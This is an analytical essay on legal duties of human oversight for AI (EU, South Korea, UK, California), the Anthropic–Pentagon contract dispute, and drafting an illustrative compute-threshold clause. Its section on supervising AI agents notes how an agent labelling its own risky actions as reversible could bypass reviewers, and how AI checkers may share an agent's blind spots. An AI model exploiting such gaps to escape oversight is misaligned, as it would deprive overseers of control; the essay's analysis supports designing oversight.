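Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, so a small tool that scores job applicants can qualify. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people, such as a recruiter using that tool, can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do.

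- **Understand** the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter should know, for example, if the provider tested the tool only on university graduates.
- **Notice automation bias**, by remaining aware that they may be prone to it.
- **Interpret** the output correctly. A score of 72 could be a probability, a rank or the share of criteria that the applicant met.
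- **Override** the system, by reversing its output or deciding not to use it in a particular case.
- **Stop** it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An inspector can check the powers to override and stop the system by trying them. The duty on automation bias is the weakest, because a provider could arguably meet it with a warning on the screen. The doctors in Qazi's trial had all taken a course on AI, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The stop button is better suited to moving machines than to software that sends letters, since stopping the hiring tool won't recall rejections it has already sent.

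All five duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Another article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article sets no number of errors that overseers must catch.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two stadium guards would each wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only 4 per cent. If the second guard sees the first one's answer and usually agrees, or if a close lookalike fools both, the figure rises towards 20 per cent. The requirement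 also doesn't apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the uses in which a false match is most likely to end in an arrest or a deportation.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the first systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale to private companies in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article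 14 until its design changes significantly.

The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish technical standards, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains. A provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the committee will largely decide what "effectively" means. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published its own guideline.

The amending law also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. The chair in Geneva made a similar change when he settled for weapons that "can be understood".

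### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Framework Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, from drinking water to loan assessments. Among other duties, businesses must ensure "human management and supervision", in the wording of FPF's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). That wording doesn't identify the supervisor or give that person any particular power.

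The science ministry supplies the detail. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a draft ministry notice turned the duties into concrete tasks, non-binding guidelines accompanied it, and courts would ultimately resolve disputes over which systems are high-impact. A ministry can correct a mistake faster than a parliament, but a bank that reads only the statute can't tell whether one supervisor is enough for 500 loan decisions an hour.

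In Britain, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Such decisions are generally legal, but if one significantly affects someone, the organisation must inform that person and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Britain therefore requires these extra safeguards when a significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

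The statute doesn't define the phrase, though ministers can specify by regulation what counts. Britain's data protection regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office, set out a test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on automated recruitment. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Its example is a hiring manager who sees applicants marked green, amber or red, studies the green ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager is meaningfully involved in the decisions about the green applicants but not the red ones, even though he clicked the button for both.

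The regulator looks at each applicant because an average can mislead. Suppose the manager spends ten minutes on each of 100 green applicants, two minutes on each of 300 amber ones and five seconds on each of 600 red ones. The average is 99 seconds per applicant, even though 600 of the 1,000 applicants got only five seconds.

The regulator also does not count the people who designed the scoring model, because they did their work long before any decision about a particular applicant. Israel took roughly the opposite position in Geneva, that judgement exercised during design should count.

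British law is looser for the security services. The rules on entirely automated decisions don't apply to an intelligence service's decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. Giving an officer two seconds to accept or reject the decision would arguably be enough. Police can sometimes omit the usual safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, if someone meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. That review could come too late for someone the decision has already harmed.

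The regulator's wider guidance is still unfinished. The regulator published a draft on 31 March 2026, which will inform a statutory code. Its successor, the Information Commission, still described the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

California's rules specify more of what human oversight requires. CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) count a review as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The duties on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

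| Rule | Person | Power | Moment | Result | Who supplies the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People the deployer assigns; two for some biometric uses | Disregard, reverse, stop | While the system is in use | Lower risks, as an aim | Standards and guidelines |
| South Korea, Article 34 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | Ministry, then courts |
| UK, section 80 | Not specified | Not specified | While taking the decision | None | Ministers, regulator, courts |
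| California | Someone who can interpret the output | Change the decision | While taking the decision | None | Mostly the rule itself |

A court can also decide that the machine made the decision earlier than its user claims. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If the same reasoning applied to targeting, an army could not avoid the label "automated decision" just by having an officer approve each name on a computer-generated list.

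### Why the AI Act doesn't apply to armies

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act's recitals give two main reasons for it: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason would be stronger if the states negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva had agreed on rules.

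The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends an image-recognition system to a civilian police force, the Act covers that use, and the police may owe duties that the army did not. A company that sells one product to both military and civilian buyers must comply for the civilian version. But the weapon is outside the Act, so the EU's detailed list of what an overseer must be able to do doesn't apply to the person supervising a drone.

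### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law sets no limit, a supplier can still try to put one in its contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" in its terms for national security customers. These phrases come from a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording.

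Amodei refused two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets automatically, with people "out of the loop entirely". He thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that current frontier models were too unreliable to power them. He wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

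Amodei's wording is narrower than the description agreed in Geneva. Both would cover a weapon like Harpy if an army built Claude into it. A ship's gun that its crew could stop would meet the Geneva description, but arguably not his, because the crew isn't "entirely" out of the loop.

The Pentagon's formula ties the contract to the law, and the law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. The department's directive requires appropriate human judgement, but the department can rewrite it. The government still has a serious argument that elected leaders should decide how to fight and that a supplier shouldn't hold a veto. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A safeguard in a contract is also weak because the Pentagon can buy a model from a company that sets fewer conditions.

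On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the exclusion. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, in which the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude in its systems posed a national security risk.

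On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation of the company. Morse predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case is mainly about procurement law, so it is unlikely to settle how much control people should keep over a weapon.

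### Do oversight duties work?

The best-known critique is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies, compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and shifting the blame for errors to the officials who oversee them. Green proposes that agencies have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the task, and that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

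Later work supports much of this. In 2025 Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination, though using the fairer system reduced it.

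The British regulator found a similar gap in real workplaces. Most employers it studied thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making some decisions alone, often because managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants. The regulator cites a survey of 1,000 personnel and recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

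These findings don't show that oversight is useless. An experiment can't reproduce the experience of professionals who have spent years learning where a tool fails, and most employers in the British study had not organised the work so that managers could review everyone. Green's burden of proof could block an algorithm that is imperfect but better than the officials it would assist. But Green is right that a legislator shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

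### When agents outrun their overseers

The evidence above mostly concerns people who review one recommendation at a time. An AI agent carries out a whole task, choosing and taking many steps without asking. In October 2026 the British regulator requested evidence on how organisations control agents, covering security, logging and legal responsibility (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In the same announcement, one of its directors warned that an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The warning makes clear that organisations must answer for their agents, but it doesn't explain how anyone could supervise them.

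Suppose a retailer's AI agents take 6,000 actions an hour, such as answering customers, changing orders and issuing refunds. If a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each, the retailer would need 50 reviewers working without a break. It could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as closing an account. If these are 1 per cent of the total and each takes five minutes to check, five reviewers would be enough. The retailer must not let its agents decide which of their own actions are hard to undo, since an action wrongly labelled as easy to undo would bypass the reviewers.

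For the other actions, the retailer could set spending limits and check a random 2 per cent. If an agent makes the same mistake 50 times, the reviewers have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance, but they have only a 2 per cent chance of seeing a single disastrous mistake. Random checks are therefore useful for finding repeated mistakes, but they can't replace approval of the most dangerous actions.

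Under this arrangement, people use their judgement to set the agent's limits rather than to decide each action, much as a commander sets a drone's area and flight time. This can be reasonable, but under the British regulator's test it probably doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in a particular decision. If an agent acting within its limits closes a customer's account, and this significantly affects the customer, the retailer would still owe the legal safeguards.

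Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if they can't judge the work, and Article 14's power to override is of little use to them if they have no grounds for disagreeing. An agent might rewrite 40,000 lines of a hospital's booking software. Tests can show that the new version books patients correctly, but a reviewer may not recognise a security flaw that nobody thought to test for. With a hiring tool, the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

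A second AI system can check the first, and this will often be the only practical option. Suppose an agent makes an error in 2 per cent of its tasks and the checker catches 90 per cent of those errors. Errors then remain in 0.2 per cent of tasks. If the checker can't detect half of the errors because it has the same weaknesses as the agent, and catches 90 per cent of the rest, errors remain in 1.1 per cent of tasks. People can estimate how many errors the checker misses by planting some, though they can't plant kinds of error they haven't thought of. Human oversight then consists mainly of using these tests to decide which tasks to give the system.

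### Requiring results or procedures

If oversight depends on tests like these, a legislator might simply require good results. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a paper from the American think tank ITIF, recommends replacing the Korean law's process-heavy articles with performance requirements. A company could then meet the standard with better software, more reviewers or both. Gaudeul's experiment favours this approach, since changing the system reduced discrimination but adding a person did not. A performance rule also doesn't assume that a human will always be the best check.

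But results are hard to measure when serious errors are rare. By the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 decisions without a serious error to support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 goes badly wrong. An employer with 40 applicants a year can't produce that many. Counting errors also requires knowing the right answer, which is often disputed in hiring and sometimes takes years to emerge in medicine.

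Procedures are easier to enforce in an individual case. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber almost 825 million euros for automatically suspending drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor reviews. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 drivers, and Uber has appealed. Under the rule against fully automated decisions, the authority did not have to prove that any particular driver was innocent. A driver who loses his income also has an interest in putting his case to a person, even if the software is usually right.

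Uber could have satisfied a purely procedural rule by hiring someone to click through the suspensions. Green's proposal addresses this problem by accepting a procedure only if there is evidence that it works. Before Article 14 applies, the EU's standards committee could likewise have providers report how many planted errors typical overseers catch at a realistic workload. A small employer could then rely on the provider's figures instead of running its own trial, as long as its recruiters had as much time per applicant as the overseers in the test.

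## Drafting a clause and testing it on cases

The EU left a standards committee to work out what "effectively" overseeing an AI system means. In Geneva, governments left each army to decide what "control and human judgment" requires. A drafter can settle more than this in advance, in six steps:

1. Name the harm that the rule should prevent.
2. Choose what brings a system under the rule: its capability, its purpose, its use, or a proxy such as computing power.
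3. Try the wording on borderline cases before adopting it.
4. State who decides whether the rule covers a system, and on what evidence.
5. Choose the verb that gives the duty its force.
6. Provide a way to revise parts of the rule without reopening the whole text.

The governments in Geneva spent years on the second step without agreeing on the first. Some expected autonomous weapons to harm civilians, while others expected them to make attacks more precise.

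### Clear wording can still be wrong

According to the British Cabinet Office's *Legislative drafting*, analysing the policy is a bigger part of a drafter's job than finding the right words. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard example of why this matters, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but whether a bicycle or a toy car counts is debatable. Lawyers call words like "vehicle" open-textured.

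*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal rules fail, uses Hart's rule against vehicles in the park to distinguish ambiguity from a bad proxy. If the rule is meant to keep out diesel fumes, it needlessly bans electric cars, and if it is meant to stop loud music, it misses portable speakers. The meaning of "vehicle" is clear in both cases, but the word doesn't track the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

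In one of the article's examples, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1967 treaty not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so on the article's reading they were never in orbit. The two countries did not agree on a ban covering these missiles until 1979.

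Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, in the first American law on driverless cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators noticed that this included ordinary new cars that could brake by themselves to avoid a collision. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed definition. Testing the first definition on a few cars already on sale would probably have revealed the problem.

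### Rules and standards

The drafter also has to decide how specific to be. "Speed limit 55" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. Some drivers are safe at 60 and others are dangerous at 50, but the police can enforce the rule more easily than the standard.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this choice to frontier AI. Specific rules give developers more certainty but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, supervising companies closely, and adding rules as regulators learn. This advice depends on regulators knowing too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. A regulator with few technical staff may be unable to do either, in which case even a crude numerical rule might work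 better.

A standard also needs someone to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that vague wording helps drafters win agreement, because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. Whether the vagueness does harm later depends on the institutions that correct misreadings. A national court can decide that a recruiter who spent five seconds on an application did not exercise oversight. But no court regularly reviews whether a commander exercised control and human judgment, so each government can keep its own reading.

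### A first draft and five systems

Suppose the harm is that AI models break into the computers of hospitals, power grids and other essential services and disable them. This is narrower than the harm in current frontier AI laws, which the Center for Data Innovation summarises as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A narrower harm is easier to test for. The following clause is an illustration and comes from no existing law:

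> A developer must ensure that a trained person can stop a covered model within one minute whenever the model acts on other people's computers. A covered model is one that the developer trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The clause uses the same threshold as the California and New York laws, and its power to stop resembles the one in Article 14. A legislature can back "must" with a fine, so the verb is less of a problem here than it was in Geneva.

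The five systems below are invented, and all of them act on other people's computers. Testers gave each one 24 hours to break into each of ten well-defended practice networks.

| System | Training operations | Networks broken into | Should the duty apply? | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office agent that manages companies' computers | 3 × 10^26 | 9 of 10 | Yes | Covered |
| Programming agent trained on the office agent's output | 4 × 10^24 | 7 of 10 | Yes | **Not covered** |
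| Film-dubbing model that uploads soundtracks to broadcasters | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0 of 10 | No | **Covered** |
| Homework tutor trained on a larger model's output | 2 × 10^23 | 0 of 10 | No | Not covered |
| Security scanner that looks for weaknesses in hospital networks | 2 × 10^26 | 8 of 10 | Yes | Covered |

The clause should cover the scanner, even though its makers would object that they built it to protect hospitals, and a purpose test would exempt it. A thief could use a stolen copy to attack a hospital, and an employee could enter the wrong address. The duty requires only that someone can stop each scan, which the company can easily arrange. The clause should likewise cover the gun that defends a warship and set a duty its operators can meet.

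The clause does not cover the programming agent, even though the agent beat seven networks. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that developers can save up to about ten times the training computation by reusing an existing model, and recommended that regulators allow for this. Multiplying the agent's figure by ten gives 4 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. They also estimated that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation can replace about 99 per cent of its training computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold counts the computation used to run a model.

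The dubbing model has the opposite problem. If it uploads soundtracks day and night, its maker needs about five full-time employees to keep one always on duty, and they protect nobody from the harm the clause addresses.

The duty also has a fault that the table doesn't show. A person who *can* stop a model within a minute may not notice that anything is wrong. If the office agent takes 100 actions a minute, it could finish an attack before its supervisor understood the first step. The Patriot officer who could have aborted his missile in 2003 had the same problem.

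### What kind of testing finds these mistakes

The Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Drafting process* sensibly tells officials to test each draft against scenarios to find unintended consequences. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) goes further and looks for ways a company could deliberately get around the EU's AI Act. Someone looking for loopholes in this way would probably have found the case of the programming agent within an hour.

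AI can do part of the work of testing a clause on cases. He et al. had a panel of AI models judge 5,000 real chatbot conversations against written principles. When the researchers revised the ambiguous principles, the models agreed with each other more often. A drafter could test a legal clause on thousands of cases in the same way.

Agreement between readers isn't enough, though. Any reader with the training records would agree that the first draft excludes the programming agent and includes the dubbing model. Readers would apply the draft consistently and still get two of the five cases wrong, so the drafter has to decide the right answer for each case before checking whether the clause includes it.

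### The second draft

This version uses computing power only to decide which models need a test, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends. It too is only an illustration.

> (1) The purpose of this section is to prevent AI models from disabling essential services.
>
> (2) If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, or mainly on the output of such a model, the developer must submit it to the regulator for testing before anyone uses it outside the test environment.
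>
> (3) The model is covered if it breaks into at least three of the regulator's ten test networks, with 24 hours for each.
>
> (4) Whenever a covered model acts on other people's computers, the developer must have a named person supervising it. That person must be able to stop the model within one minute, and their team must have caught at least 45 of 50 harmful actions that the regulator planted in a trial.
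>
> (5) The regulator must review the figures and tests in this section every six months, and may change them after publishing its reasons.

The programming agent now needs a test because its developer trained it on the office agent's output, and its seven successes make it subject to the duty. The dubbing model also needs a test, but no further duty applies to it. The office agent and the scanner remain covered.

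Paragraph (1) states a purpose that a court can use to interpret the rest of the clause. If a developer argued that "mainly" means 51 per cent and that it had used only 50, a judge could ask which reading of the word better protects hospitals. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such purpose clauses for AI rules, but concedes that there is little evidence on how well they work.

Paragraph (5) covers tests as well as figures because an American agency allowed to update only a compute threshold might not be able to switch to a better measure, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns. The ordinary procedure for changing an American regulation can take several months to several years. An agency can skip parts of it for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did for a rule on AI chips in October 2023, and Congress can authorise a faster procedure in the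 statute. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that any threshold will become obsolete and that drafters should therefore make easy updating central to the design.

### What the second draft costs

The second draft is nearly four times as long as the first, which correctly left out the homework tutor. The second requires the tutor's developer to submit it for testing, because a larger model wrote most of its training text. Many small models were trained in a similar way. The drafter could exempt models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, but developers could then stay just under that figure. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the American rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training, but a developer could avoid that rule too by stopping at 14 per cent.

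The lower threshold also covers more large models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and none above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that frontier training computation grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate it increases tenfold in about 18 months, so the regulator would have many more models to test now.

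Building the test networks would be the largest expense, and the attempts would cost little by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest network. Ten networks that hard would take the same team more than four years, and the regulator would have to keep replacing them.

Developers lose certainty as well. Under the first draft, a company could work out from its training plan whether the duty would apply. Now it has to wait for the test, and luck affects the result. If a model has a probability *p* of breaking into each network, and the networks are independent, then

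P(covered) = 1 − [(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)^8]

A model that breaks into 20 per cent of such networks in the long run has a 32 per cent chance of breaking into at least three out of ten. A model that breaks into half of them has about a 5 per cent chance of falling below three, in which case the duty would not apply to it. With 40 networks and a pass mark of 12, the weaker model's chance of being covered would fall to about 9 per cent, but the regulator would have to build four times as many networks.

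The draft also gives the regulator a lot of power, because whoever builds the networks largely decides which models are covered. It assumes a capable regulator exists, too. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that AI policy concentrates too much on the content of rules and too little on the institutions that make and apply them, such as a register of frontier models. Without a register, the regulator might never learn that the programming agent exists.

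These drawbacks are probably acceptable when the harm is as serious as a disabled hospital. For a duty to publish a safety document, the first draft's threshold would be enough, because wrongly covering the dubbing company would burden it only slightly.

### Are weapons talks a good model?

Some researchers think arms control is the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear comparison for three reasons. AI has many uses, most of them civilian. It has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium, since chips can be smuggled and engineers keep finding ways to use fewer of them. And a country gains from AI incrementally, whereas even one old nuclear bomb changes its position. They would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the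 International Civil Aviation Organization.

The objection about ingredients applies much less to the Geneva talks, because an army can build an autonomous drone from ordinary cameras and chips. Autonomy also comes in degrees, which is partly why it was hard to define. But the objection about civilian uses still applies, because the Geneva description covers only weapons, while an AI rule can easily catch a homework tutor. An overly broad definition therefore does more damage in AI law, where it imposes costs on harmless businesses, than in a non-binding text about weapons.

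The institutions differ even more. A parliament could pass the sample clause by majority, and no company could block it by objecting to one word. The regulator could demand training records and run the model, which no foreign inspector can do with an army's drone. Arms agreements seldom provide comparable oversight. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 of them and found that nearly 40 per cent had none.

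Compulsory disclosure has limits, however, because the developer still knows far more than the regulator about how it built the model, and it keeps the records. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could get around a threshold if the counting rules let them leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project. A regulator also can't demand the records of a training run unless it knows the run took place.

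Governments in Geneva were also defining their own weapons, which gave them a direct reason to choose a definition that excluded those weapons. Legislators mostly write AI rules for other people, so they mostly lack that reason, but lobbying still pushes them to spare existing products. In May 2024, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with enough computation to match such a model's performance. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the part about performance with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. The earlier wording might have covered the sample programming agent, but the later wording clearly would not.

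Speed is another difference. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can alter global security faster than states can design rules. An AI law that took 13 years to define its subject would come too late to be useful. But the Pentagon's 2012 phrase about selecting and engaging targets still fits today's drones, while compute thresholds from 2023 already fit today's AI models badly. A description of what a system does can last much longer than a number, so the drafter should keep the description of the harm in the statute and put the figures where a regulator can change them.

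A comparison can be useful even where the policies don't transfer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many use it to learn what won't work for AI. Anyone designing a forum for AI rules can treat the consensus rule as a similar warning.

The resemblance becomes much closer if governments negotiate limits on AI with each other. They would again be defining their own systems, with no common court and no way to outvote a state that refuses. Monitoring chips might help them check compliance, but, as War on the Rocks puts it, verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Even the sample clause would be much harder to agree on, because the United States and China would both have to accept a duty on models that act on "other people's computers", and both have intelligence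 agencies that break into such computers.
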